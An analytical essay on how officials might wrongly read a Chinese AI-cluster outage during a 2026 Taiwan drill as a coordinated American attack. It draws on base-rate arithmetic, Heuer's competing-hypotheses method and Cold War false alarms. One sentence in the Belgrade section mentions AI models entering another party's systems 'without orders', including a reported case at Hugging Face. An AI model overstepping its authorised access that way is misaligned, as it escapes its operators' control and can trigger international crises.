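Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability of events that had never happened by first treating every probability as equally likely, then updating on each occasion when the event did not occur. After n such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). If analysts have watched ten leading clusters for two years without seeing a day-long outage, they have 20 quiet cluster-years, and the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5 percent per cluster each year. But a rate of 13 percent would also be consistent with that record. If any of the ten clusters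 then had such an outage during a 14-day crisis, a 1 percent prior would rise to 34 percent using the 4.5 percent rate, but to 15 percent using the 13 percent rate. Analysts who report only one of these results hide how uncertain they are.

### When the two series are not independent

Sennott and Barrett's team both assumed that alarms occur independently. Sennott called the assumption conservative because alarms that tend to cluster would overlap more often. Clustering also makes an overlap weaker evidence of a plan, since more overlaps would happen without one.

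A summit can affect the timing of both military drills and AI announcements, so the two can coincide without anyone coordinating them. Officials in Taipei linked China's November drills to the upcoming Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. An AI company might hurry an announcement before the same summit if it expected leaders to discuss AI, or delay one to avoid being blamed for a quarrel. Elections and anniversaries can have the same effect.

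The evidence that summits change Chinese flights is mixed. Connell found an average of only four aircraft a day near Taiwan from November 14 to 20, 2026, the week of the Shenzhen meetings. But The Daily Signal's *What to Expect in PLA Activities Near Taiwan* reports that activity stayed normal for the season after Xi's meetings with the American president in November of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Both findings may be right, since flights could dip during a summit and return to normal afterwards. A foreign intelligence source quoted by AsiaOne gave a seasonal explanation, that China usually holds drills late in the year because the weather is calmer. Any industry that announces its products in autumn could therefore make news at the same time as the drills, even if the two are unconnected.

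The rates also change. The Daily Signal counts an average of 3.25 Chinese aircraft a day crossing the median line in the five months before May 2024 and 11.7 in the five months after. An analyst still using the old rate would have judged a run of coincidences to be remarkable when they were normal at the new rate.

People also notice more during a crisis. Suppose that in ordinary times foreign analysts hear of two cluster outages a year but miss eight others. When the PLA begins a drill, they start watching every large cluster and miss none. Outages are no more frequent than before, but the rate the analysts observe rises from two a year to ten, and the chance of seeing one in 14 days rises from 7 percent to 32 percent. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to less than 3.

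One event may also cause the other without any hostile plan. A cluster's operators might hear of the drill and rush out a security update that crashes the system. Beijing might order a shutdown as a precaution, or the PLA might extend a drill because an American announcement had alarmed its commanders. In each case officials would be wrong to call the events a coincidence, but wrongly inferring an American attack would have worse consequences.

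### Evidence that only one explanation predicts

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, set out a method for such problems in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list every reasonable explanation and every piece of evidence, then check each piece against every explanation. Heuer likened evidence that fits every explanation to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but not what the illness is. Analysts should set such evidence aside and try to reject explanations, because plenty of evidence can fit a wrong one.

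For the drill and the stopped cluster in the invented case, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | Evidence that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Coincidence | The PLA set the drill's date months ago, and a worn part explains the outage |
| Common cause | Both events follow the date of a summit or election, and so did similar events in other years |
| The drill prompted the outage | Operators acted after hearing of the drill, perhaps on an official's order |
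| One plan | The same people prepared both events before either began |

All four explanations are consistent with the two events happening within days of each other, so the timing doesn't help anyone choose between them. Finding hidden foreign code in the cluster would not show that anyone had used it that week, because intelligence services plant such code in peacetime in case they need it later. Investigators would also need to find a command that activated the code and evidence tying that command to the drill.

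Analysts can add new evidence to the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the outage has raised the probability of a plan to 11 percent, and engineers then find a failed cooling pump. If there were a plan, saboteurs might have arranged such a convincing fault 5 percent of the time. Without one, a pump might be the cause 60 percent of the time. The ratio is 1 to 12, which brings the probability back to 1 percent. Analysts can multiply ratios like this only if the pieces of evidence are separate, so two agencies' reports of the same intercepted call count as one piece.

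The method works best when analysts commit to a test before the result comes in. The Indo-Pacific Studies Center's *Chinese Military Power* (2026) did this with China's coast guard, which began patrolling east of Taiwan on June 1 and replaced its ships there on July 4. The center thought Beijing might be setting up a permanent patrol. It said one change of ships could not confirm this, but a second in August or September, without an interruption, would. Without a second change, the patrol had probably been temporary. In November, Connell recorded coast guard patrols in those waters on the 12th and the 30th and none in between, which looks more like occasional visits.

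It is doubtful that Heuer's method makes analysts more accurate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to analysts newly trained in the method and to untrained colleagues. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging several analysts' answers helped much more than the training. During a crisis, an adviser could use the table to decide what to look for and ask several people separately for the probability.

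### AI announcements during the 2026 surge

The Chinese military surge of October and November 2026 fell in the same weeks as an unusual run of AI news, including several mathematical results. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported two of them on his blog. *The Mathocalypse* (2026) covers OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) covers proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page human proof. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof about fluids.

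Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, tracked Google's Gemini releases, and Anthropic presented its new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement most likely to interest a military reader came from Google DeepMind. Digg reported in November that the company's AI agents had helped find two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption.

| 2026 | AI announcements | Chinese military and political events |
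|---|---|---|
| October 1–12 | 6th: Unique Games proof | |
| October 13–25 | | 13th–14th: the carrier Liaoning enters the western Pacific |
| October 26–31 | 26th: local smoothing proof; Axiom Math's checked proof. 28th: Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis's ranking | 28th: Taiwan places the carrier east of the Philippines. 29th: Beijing announces changes to military colleges |
| November 1–7 | Early November: RSA weaknesses | 2nd: busiest day of the year for aircraft near Taiwan. 4th: joint patrol |
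| November 8–14 | 9th: Claude Fable 5.2 results | 12th: joint patrol; Xi's speech on Taiwan |
| November 15–21 | 18th: Gemini 4 Neon. 20th: Navier–Stokes proof without an outside force | Summit week in Shenzhen. 21st: joint patrol |
| November 22–30 | 23rd: VP ≠ VNP proofs | 27th: joint patrol. 28th: Taiwan's local elections |

The calendar is far from complete, but it lists nine AI announcements in 61 days, or about one a week. At that rate, a two-week military operation had at least an 86 percent chance of coinciding with an announcement. Google alone had released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, so its releases would have coincided with almost any such operation.

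Matching individual days is no more informative. In November, PLA activity stood out on five days, the 2nd and the four patrol days. None of the four AI announcements with firm November dates fell on those days. If the announcements had been scattered at random, the chance of no match would have been (25/30)^4, or 48 percent. The lack of a match is therefore no evidence against a link, and a single match would have been very little evidence for one.

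The order of events is better evidence. If the PLA had been reacting to American AI announcements, its deployment should have begun after them. The carrier left before eight of the nine announcements, and the only earlier one was about a theorem on approximation. Taiwan's defense ministry had also correctly predicted large drills at that time of year, and that prediction required no knowledge of AI.

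Someone convinced that the events are connected could still mistake a coincidence of dates for evidence. Morris and colleagues report that on October 29, one day after Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead and three days after OpenAI published its proof, China's defense ministry announced a reorganization of military education, including colleges for "unmanned and intelligent engineering". A government cannot plan the reorganization of several universities in three days. The same announcement also renamed the schools for noncommissioned officers, which has no obvious link to AI.

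Neither the officials nor the intelligence source quoted by AsiaOne mentioned AI when they explained the surge. Nor did the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute in their joint assessment, as 洪 summarized it. They thought Beijing wanted to weaken Taiwanese confidence in the island's defenses and in American help. Their disagreement with Yang over the number of exercises did not involve AI either. Someone may have suggested a link to AI in a less prominent outlet or a classified report, but the main public explanations did not include one.

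Autumn 2026 was an easy case, though, because every AI event on the calendar was of a common kind. If a leading Chinese cluster had had a long, unexplained outage on November 2, the day of the 49 aircraft, officials could not have dismissed it so quickly.

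## How past crises turned coincidences into supposed plans

If a long outage happened on the same day as sorties by 49 Chinese aircraft, officials would be tempted to see a plan. Researchers have studied this temptation since the 1960s. In several earlier crises, officials did mistake coincidences for plans, sometimes while nuclear bombers were on alert.

### Why people see plans

In the best-known account, *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Jervis (1968) proposed that governments tend to see each other's behavior as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see what a government finally does, but not the quarrels, compromises and ignored instructions behind it. They therefore look for a rational purpose, even if they know that no such purpose would explain their own government's policies. Jervis mentions research that found a similar tendency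 in domestic politics, where Democrats and Republicans in Congress each thought the other party was more united. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he added that people are slow to recognize accidents and coincidences and tend to see plans and conspiracies instead.

Richards Heuer, who devised the method for comparing explanations, gave a related reason in *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, a chapter of his 1999 CIA handbook. Analysts usually have to make a story out of scattered facts, and a deliberate act fits into a coherent story more easily than a blunder does. Proof of a blunder also tends to emerge late, after officials have written memoirs and governments have opened their files.

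Heuer's best example is the German bombing of London. Londoners noticed clusters of hits, worked out theories of what the Germans were aiming at, and used them to decide where to live. In 1946 the actuary R. D. Clarke published a test of whether flying-bomb hits were more clustered than chance would produce. He divided part of south London into 576 equal squares and counted 537 hits. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 227 squares should have had no hits, and 229 had none. About 39 should have had three or more, and 43 did. The Germans were bombing London deliberately, but the clusters were not evidence of which areas they were aiming at.

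Jervis's first hypothesis is that leaders fit new information into their existing theories, and he thought they do so most when the information is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the wrong colors, such as black diamonds. The subjects took longer to recognize these cards than normal ones, and some at first mistook them for normal cards.

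People also interpret a message according to what is already on their minds. On November 27, 1941, Washington warned General Walter Short in Hawaii to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was worried about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. His airmen parked their planes close together to make them easier to guard, and the planes were lined up on the ground when Japanese pilots attacked ten days later.

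Training can have a similar effect. Jervis describes a study in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. In another, executives given the same facts about a company each found the problem in their own department. If a Chinese cluster stopped during a drill, a cyber specialist, a PLA analyst and an AI engineer would probably disagree about the cause, each finding it in their own field.

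Jervis did not think this was simply irrational. Nobody can interpret facts without a theory, and a leader who changed theories with every odd report would be useless. He points out that Winston Churchill interpreted each of Hitler's moves to fit his own beliefs as much as Neville Chamberlain did, but Churchill was right because his beliefs were better. Jervis offered his ideas as hypotheses, supported by experiments and by cases he chose. He did not count how often leaders who saw a plan were correct, so his work explains why false links are tempting but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

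Knowing about these biases doesn't help much. The CIA handbook compares them to optical illusions, which still fool people who understand them. An official who tried to correct for them by dismissing every apparent pattern would risk another Pearl Harbor. In *Pearl Harbor*, the standard study of that failure, Wohlstetter (1962) found that American officials had received real signals of Japanese intentions, including decoded cables and reports of ship movements, but could not pick them out from the "noise", her word for the mass of conflicting or wrong information that arrived with them. The Japanese fleet's lack of radio traffic was also a signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that it carried considerable information, which the Americans misread.

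### Suez, November 1956

On November 5, 1956, while Soviet troops were putting down an uprising in Hungary, British and French paratroopers landed in Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal that summer. The same day, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent notes to London and Paris asking what position they would be in if stronger states attacked them with rockets.

Alan Phillips, a campaigner for nuclear abolition, tells a famous story about that night in a list of nuclear mishaps published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The American military headquarters in Europe received four reports: unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet-made MiG fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Turkish Straits. Together they looked like the start of a Soviet intervention. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President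 Dwight Eisenhower, reportedly feared the reports might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes. According to Phillips, the aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the Canberra had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a routine exercise.

Archives and later research support only part of this story. *Suez Crisis, 1956* (Hill, 1974), a study for the US Navy, used classified State and Defense Department records, which show the reports arriving over several days. On November 6, an American naval commander was trying to confirm the story of jets over Turkey. A message about six Soviet warships is dated November 7, and word of the Canberra came on November 8. News of the Canberra cannot have arrived on the night of November 5, because the Syrians shot the plane down on November 6, the last day of the fighting.

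| Report | What officials feared | What later evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Jets over Turkey | Soviet aircraft on their way to the Middle East | Britain's Foreign Office found no reliable evidence of them. The swans are possible but poorly documented |
| MiGs in Syria | Soviet "volunteer" pilots | Probably Egyptian aircraft sheltering from British and French bombs |
| Canberra lost over Syria | Soviet or Czech pilots shot it down | Syrian pilots shot it down in British-made Meteor jets |
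| Warships in the Turkish Straits | A Soviet naval move into the Mediterranean | The Foreign Office found no reliable evidence that Moscow had asked for passage |

The Canberra is the most instructive of the four because a real attack was wrongly linked to Moscow. British officials assumed that Soviet or Czech instructors had shot the plane down, because Syria had no pilots qualified to fly MiGs. *Canberra Down!* (Nicolle, 2003) confirms that Syria had no such pilots, but reports that most of its MiGs were still in crates. Syrians flying older Meteors shot the plane down, using a Syrian ground controller and a plan by an Egyptian. The American navy took the loss as a sign that Soviet volunteers had probably arrived.

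A trip to the Soviet Union by Syria's president made reports of MiGs in Syria more believable. Time's *The Threat of War*, an article from that month, describes how a first alarm about Soviet fighters there faded within hours, when intelligence officers concluded that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had sent his own planes to Syria for safety. Then Israeli intelligence reported 24 more, with Russian crews. This seemed plausible because Syria's president had just made the trip with his defense minister. Phillips uses the same trip as the innocent explanation for the fighters.

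No one cleared up these errors quickly. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on November 6, but by the 8th the entire US Navy was on a wartime alert. Hill thinks the fear of a wider war peaked only after the shooting in Egypt stopped. The American ambassador in Moscow began to doubt the reports. On November 15, after the rumors had circulated for more than a week, the embassy in London passed on a British memorandum that reviewed the main ones and found no reliable evidence for them.

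The four reports probably did not bring the world close to nuclear war. On November 6 the head of the US Navy estimated that the Soviets would almost certainly not attack Britain or France themselves. Later accounts have also exaggerated the story. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *A Series of Misinterpretations* says NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, almost triggered the strikes, but the two countries did not set up NORAD until 1957.

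Soviet forces did act unusually that autumn. Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, reports from newly declassified intelligence that the Soviet Union tested a 900-kiloton nuclear weapon on November 17, outside its usual season, and that more than 20 bombers flew from Moscow toward the North Pole two or three days later. Maloney regards the bomber flight as a clear signal to Washington, and it may have been. The test is weaker evidence of a response to Suez, because Khrushchev had spoken of it in late October, before Bulganin sent his notes, and a source connected it with Khrushchev's wish for a test ban.

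CIA analysts may have made a false link of their own two months earlier. In September the Soviet Union cancelled leave for its entire armed forces, which looked like a step toward mobilization. The CIA thought Moscow was signalling to Britain and France over Suez. Apparently nobody connected the order with Poland, where unrest was growing and Soviet divisions moved in October. Maloney does not prove that Poland was the reason. But Khrushchev faced both crises that September, and the analysts attributed his order to Suez, the one Washington was watching.

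### Silent lines in 1961 and a false missile in 1962

On the night of November 24, 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran America's nuclear bombers, lost all its links to NORAD and to the radars that watched for Soviet missiles. The links followed several routes that were supposed to be independent, including commercial telephone lines. To SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, either an enemy had cut the lines or they had all happened to fail at once. He put every SAC base in the United States on alert, and B-52 crews started their engines.

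A B-52 was already in the air near Thule, the radar site in Greenland. SAC radioed the crew, who contacted the site and reported that there had been no attack. The cause turned out to be an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado, through which all the supposedly separate lines ran.

Power was right to find a coincidence hard to believe, but he overlooked a common cause. Suppose that two independent lines are each down for one hour in 1,000. They will be down together for one hour in a million. If they share a relay that is down for one hour in 10,000, they will be down together about 100 times as often. Two AI clusters that use the same software update or electricity supplier could also fail together, and officials who thought the clusters were independent would mistake one failure for two attacks.

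This account comes from Phillips, who took disputed details from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan. At least one detail is wrong. Phillips lists three radar sites, but the one in England did not begin operating until 1963.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 produced several alarms of this kind. Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the order for pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. Someone contacted Duluth, and a car raced onto the runway to stop the aircraft.

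Three days later, just before 9 a.m., operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD alerted its whole command. Then 9:02 passed without an explosion, and Moorestown explained the mistake. Radio Moscow was broadcasting Khrushchev's decision to remove his missiles at about the same time.

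The crisis had weakened two safeguards at Moorestown. The radars that should have checked its report were not working, and the office that normally warned operators about passing satellites had been busy with other crisis work. That afternoon, a newly opened radar in Laredo, Texas, misidentified another satellite as two missiles. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown and therefore trusted it more, but again no missiles landed.

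When SAC went to its second-highest level of alert on October 24, Britain's bomber force was already holding an unrelated exercise. Its commander extended the exercise because of Cuba and later had his nuclear forces ready to launch within 15 minutes, without authorization from the prime minister or the defense minister. Phillips thinks Moscow would probably have interpreted the British and American actions as a joint plan. His inference is reasonable, but he offers no Soviet evidence for it.

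### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It came at a tense time. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September. In October a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, and two days later the United States invaded Grenada. New American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

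According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, Moscow told its stations during NATO's annual Able Archer exercise in November 1983 that American bases had gone on alert. It suggested that the reason might be the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut or the countdown to a nuclear attack. If Gordievsky remembered correctly, the KGB was considering whether the alert and the exercise were parts of a single plan of attack.

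The case for a real war scare rests largely on American documents. In a 1990 review, declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described Soviet air units on alert in East Germany and Poland. It concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe during the alert, wrote in a 1989 letter, since published, that some Soviet aircraft had been readied with nuclear bombs. He had advised against raising the American alert level in response.

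The historian Simon Miles rejects this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries. Miles argues that Soviet bloc intelligence knew about the exercise, had followed it in earlier years, and did not mistake it for an attack. The CIA had similarly judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board later criticized that judgment as too confident.

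The two sides disagree less about what the aircraft did than about what Soviet leaders thought. A Soviet air commander might load bombs as a standard precaution during a NATO nuclear exercise, even if Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, did not expect an attack. Historians who infer Andropov's fears from the alert may be making the error Jervis described, of treating the actions of one part of a government as the considered policy of the whole. There is good evidence that some units went on alert, but only weak evidence that Soviet leaders nearly ordered a nuclear attack.

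The evidence is better for an alarm six weeks earlier, on September 26, when Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Ground radars then detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

### Solar Sunrise, February 1998

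In early February 1998, the United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf for possible air strikes on Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. On February 3, Air Force monitors noticed an intruder in a computer at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. More intrusions followed at other bases, all through the same known flaw in the Solaris operating system. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

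Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Michael Vatis, who headed the FBI center for such cases, later told Congress that the timing and the Middle Eastern connection had led many military officials to suspect Iraq. The intruders had entered unclassified systems, but the military used such systems for logistics and pay, so an enemy could have used them to slow the deployment. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Bill Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyberwar.

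The FBI traced the connections back from one provider to the next, with court orders where necessary. The provider in the Emirates had only relayed the traffic. On February 25 agents searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March, Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had coached them.

The searches came 22 days after the first alarm. By then the danger of war had eased, because Iraq had agreed to a deal on inspections two days earlier. The trail also ended in places where American investigators could get help from a judge or a friendly police force. If it had ended at a company in Shanghai during a Taiwan crisis, they might never have identified the person at the keyboard.

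Also in 1998, investigators began to uncover Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts from American military and research computers, which they traced to Russia. Officials who had concluded from the earlier case that intruders were usually teenagers would have been wrong.

### What exposed the errors

In most of these cases, someone found evidence that did not depend on the first report. Some of the same checks would be available for an AI event, but they would usually be weaker.

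| Check | Where it worked | Nearest equivalent for a stopped AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A second kind of sensor | 1983, ground radars saw no missiles | Power use and satellite images, which may show that the cluster is idle but not why |
| Contact with the site | 1961 and 1962, Thule and Duluth | A call to the operator, which is easy at home and difficult across the Pacific |
| A prediction with a deadline | 1962, no explosion at 9:02 | None, unless analysts write one |
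| Following the trail | 1998, back to California | The operator's own records |
| A sceptic who knows the subject | 1956 and 1983 | AI engineers, if leaders have them in the room |

Officers handling missile warnings had a great advantage because they could check an alarm against a second sensor. On November 9, 1979, screens at four American command centers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had fed test data into the warning system, an incident that Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) also describes. Within six minutes, officers had learned that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected any missiles. Governments had spent billions of dollars on separate instruments to find out whether missiles were coming, but no government has anything similar for finding out why a foreign AI cluster stopped.

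A backup can also add to the confusion. During the power failure in the northeastern United States in November 1965, alarms for detecting nuclear explosions should have shown only that they had lost contact. Instead, faulty circuits caused two of them, in different cities, to signal explosions. The supposed explosions seemed to explain the blackout, and the civilian emergency planning office went on full alert. Sagan argues more generally that backup systems can cause accidents, because they make the whole system harder to understand and because people who trust them take more risks.

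Contact with the site worked because General Power believed the B-52 crew, who were on his side. A Chinese engineer who told an American official that a pump had failed would be much less convincing, even if somebody had arranged the call. Trusted operators can also be mistaken, as Cloudflare's engineers were when they suspected an attack in 2025.

A prediction with a deadline may be the easiest check to adapt. A missile report comes with a time and place of impact, so officers who can wait a few minutes will learn whether it was true. An outage comes with no such prediction, so analysts would have to write one in advance, as Jervis also advised. In the invented case, officials who suspect a coordinated American attack on Chinese AI could write down what else it should cause within 48 hours, such as failures at other leading clusters that share no supplier with the first. If nothing happened,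 they should become less confident in their suspicion, though sabotage of a single target would also cause no further failures.

Scepticism is the easiest safeguard. Jervis recommended giving someone the job of defending the unpopular explanation, preferably someone who believes it. He thought the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if an official in 1941 had been assigned to prove that Japan would strike there. In a Taiwan crisis, the unpopular explanation for an AI failure could be a faulty cooling pump in the first hours and sabotage a week later, so the assignment would have to change as the prevailing opinion did.

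### Cases that ended badly

The history of false alarms makes checking them look more reliable than it is, because writers choose alarms that ended well and call them near misses. Many records are also unavailable. Phillips notes that NORAD's logs for October 24, 1962, when a Soviet satellite exploded in orbit, were still classified when he wrote. Soviet files on similar mistakes are even harder to obtain.

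Phillips listed 20 incidents. If each had a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been 0.99^20, or 82 percent. So the good record is hardly evidence against a 1 percent risk. It seems to be stronger evidence against a 10 percent risk, which would have left only a 12 percent chance of avoiding war. But even this is less reassuring than it looks, because a full nuclear war would probably have left no historians to record it.

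Historians have documented a false alarm that ended in war. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. The false alarm came two nights later, when the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours Captain John Herrick, the commander at the scene, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful. He blamed freak weather and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action.

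Washington had a call from the site and a sceptic who knew the subject, but it also had intercepted North Vietnamese messages that seemed to independently confirm a second attack. Herrick had wavered too, and cabled later that day that he thought the original ambush was real. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and on August 7 Congress passed the resolution that he used as his authority to fight in Vietnam. Decades later, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, found that there had been no second attack and that officials had misread the intercepts, some of which concerned the recovery of boats damaged in the first attack.

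## How the other government would read the same events, and whether it would use force

Lyndon Johnson had little reason to fear retaliation against American cities when he bombed North Vietnam over an attack that had not happened. A president who wrongly blamed China would face a nuclear-armed government that might also be misreading the same events. In the invented case, leaders in Washington and Beijing would each have to guess what the other side believed about the AGI claim, the drill and the stopped cluster. A wrong guess would lead to war only if leaders on one side also decided that the likely gains from using force outweighed the harm.

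### The Belgrade embassy, 1999

Late on May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people. President Bill Clinton called the bombing a tragic mistake and apologized. In June he sent Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, to Beijing with a detailed explanation.

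According to Pickering, the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred meters away. An officer had located the agency from street addresses, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The databases that should have stopped the strike still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer had doubted that the building was the arms agency, but the strike went ahead.

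China's government called the explanation "anything but convincing", and it had some sensible reasons to doubt it. The arms agency was the only target in the air war that the CIA had proposed, and the aircraft was one of the most advanced in the world. Chinese officials asked how a military that could fly from Missouri and put five bombs on one building could have used an old map. In 2002, a writer using the name Zong Hairen published an account of the leadership's emergency meeting. In that account, Li Peng, then second in the party's hierarchy, called the bombing a carefully prepared plot. Historians can't confirm that the account is genuine, though it fits what the government said in public.

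The public evidence suggests that NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was an accident. In 2000, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the bombing. Two European newspapers reported in October 1999 that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals, but they relied on unnamed sources, and Washington and London denied the claim.

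In the invented case, Chinese officials would similarly disbelieve an American denial. The US government might say that a company's model had got into the Chinese cluster without orders, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. But an American company had announced the most capable AI in the world on day 2, so Chinese officials might well ask how its makers could have been so careless. Such an impressive claim would make an accident a day later harder to believe.

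Beijing did not respond to the bombing with force. President Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's calls for about a week, and China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control. Crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing. By November the two governments had agreed terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. Fiona Cunningham, in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), traces part of China's later investment in precise missiles and cyberweapons to the shock of 1999. So Chinese leaders can believe an attack was deliberate and still hold back, at least when they are much weaker, but they now have many of the weapons they lacked in 1999.

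### How Chinese experts and officers see American power

The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing asked dozens of senior experts about the risks to China's security in 2026. Of ten risks, they ranked tension in the Taiwan Strait first and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth. They judged each risk by its probability, its severity, how much China could control it and how closely it was tied to the others.

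CISS warns that the East China Sea, the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea could flare up together "under U.S. strategic orchestration". An adviser who holds this view would be more inclined from the start to think that a drill, an announcement and an outage are parts of one American plan. If the adviser's initial probability is high enough, a single rare outage can make such a plan look more likely than not.

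The experts also saw risks from actors other than Washington. They thought a cyberattack on China could come from a state, a private group or even a telephone-fraud gang, and that the difficulty of identifying the attacker would raise the risk of retaliation. They worried, too, that a third party might attack Taiwan's infrastructure and draw the larger powers into a crisis.

The survey's appendix lists mistakes that observers made about 2025, such as expecting American tariffs to wreck Chinese exports. It warns against both too much alarm and too much optimism. But it lists no case of observers exaggerating American hostility or coordination, the mistake that would matter most in the invented case.

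At least some Chinese officers take AGI seriously. In January 2025 the PLA's newspaper published a long article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer system for war games. The two expected AGI to change war more than earlier technologies had, mainly by speeding up science. They thought it might reduce miscalculation but also make leaders overconfident, and that it could favor the attacker so strongly that striking first became the best defense. They wrote that armies with no experience of AGI would easily overestimate an opponent's AGI, and urged readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy that had it.

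A PLA officer might feel a similar fear on day 2. But this is a single article from a discussion section, and no later article clearly follows it up. PLA writing since then has mostly covered practical matters such as buying AI systems and connecting them to command networks.

### What would reach Xi

Xi would get a summary that had passed through the company, a ministry or security service, and his own staff, rather than an engineer's log from the stopped cluster. A company manager who had lost weeks of work on a national project might prefer to blame foreign sabotage, while a security official might prefer to blame the company, and both could sincerely believe their own explanations.

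In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost compares how governments inform their leaders in crises. He finds that leaders miscalculate more often when agencies have poor access to them or don't share information with one another. The finding applies to many countries but is especially worrying for China after the recent purges. In January 2026, investigations of Zhang Youxia and the PLA's chief of joint staff left the Central Military Commission with two members, Xi and one vice-chairman, down from an original seven.

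Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official who had met Zhang, regarded him as the serving officer best able to give Xi an honest view of the PLA's abilities and the losses a war would bring. Officers who have watched so many superiors disappear may hesitate to give Xi bad news. But Xi removed many of these men because he did not trust them, and a leader who doubts his own generals may be slower to order them into a difficult war. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which effect is stronger.

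Xi may also interpret an apparent American provocation as a trap. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that he had told Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, that Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan, and that he would not take the bait. If he meant it, his suspicion could be a reason for restraint, since attacking would give the Americans the war he thinks they want.

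### How Washington reads China's aims

American officials would have to decide what the stopped cluster had been for. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a former Obama administration official, used four interpretations of Chinese policy to examine whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. He concluded that a messy mixture of all four is the best description. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

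An official could find support for quite different readings:

- The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 mainly sets targets for using AI widely, with adoption of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.
- Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress, partly because of limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.
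- DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's destination.
- The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a translator's choice can turn an industrial policy into a race for superintelligence.

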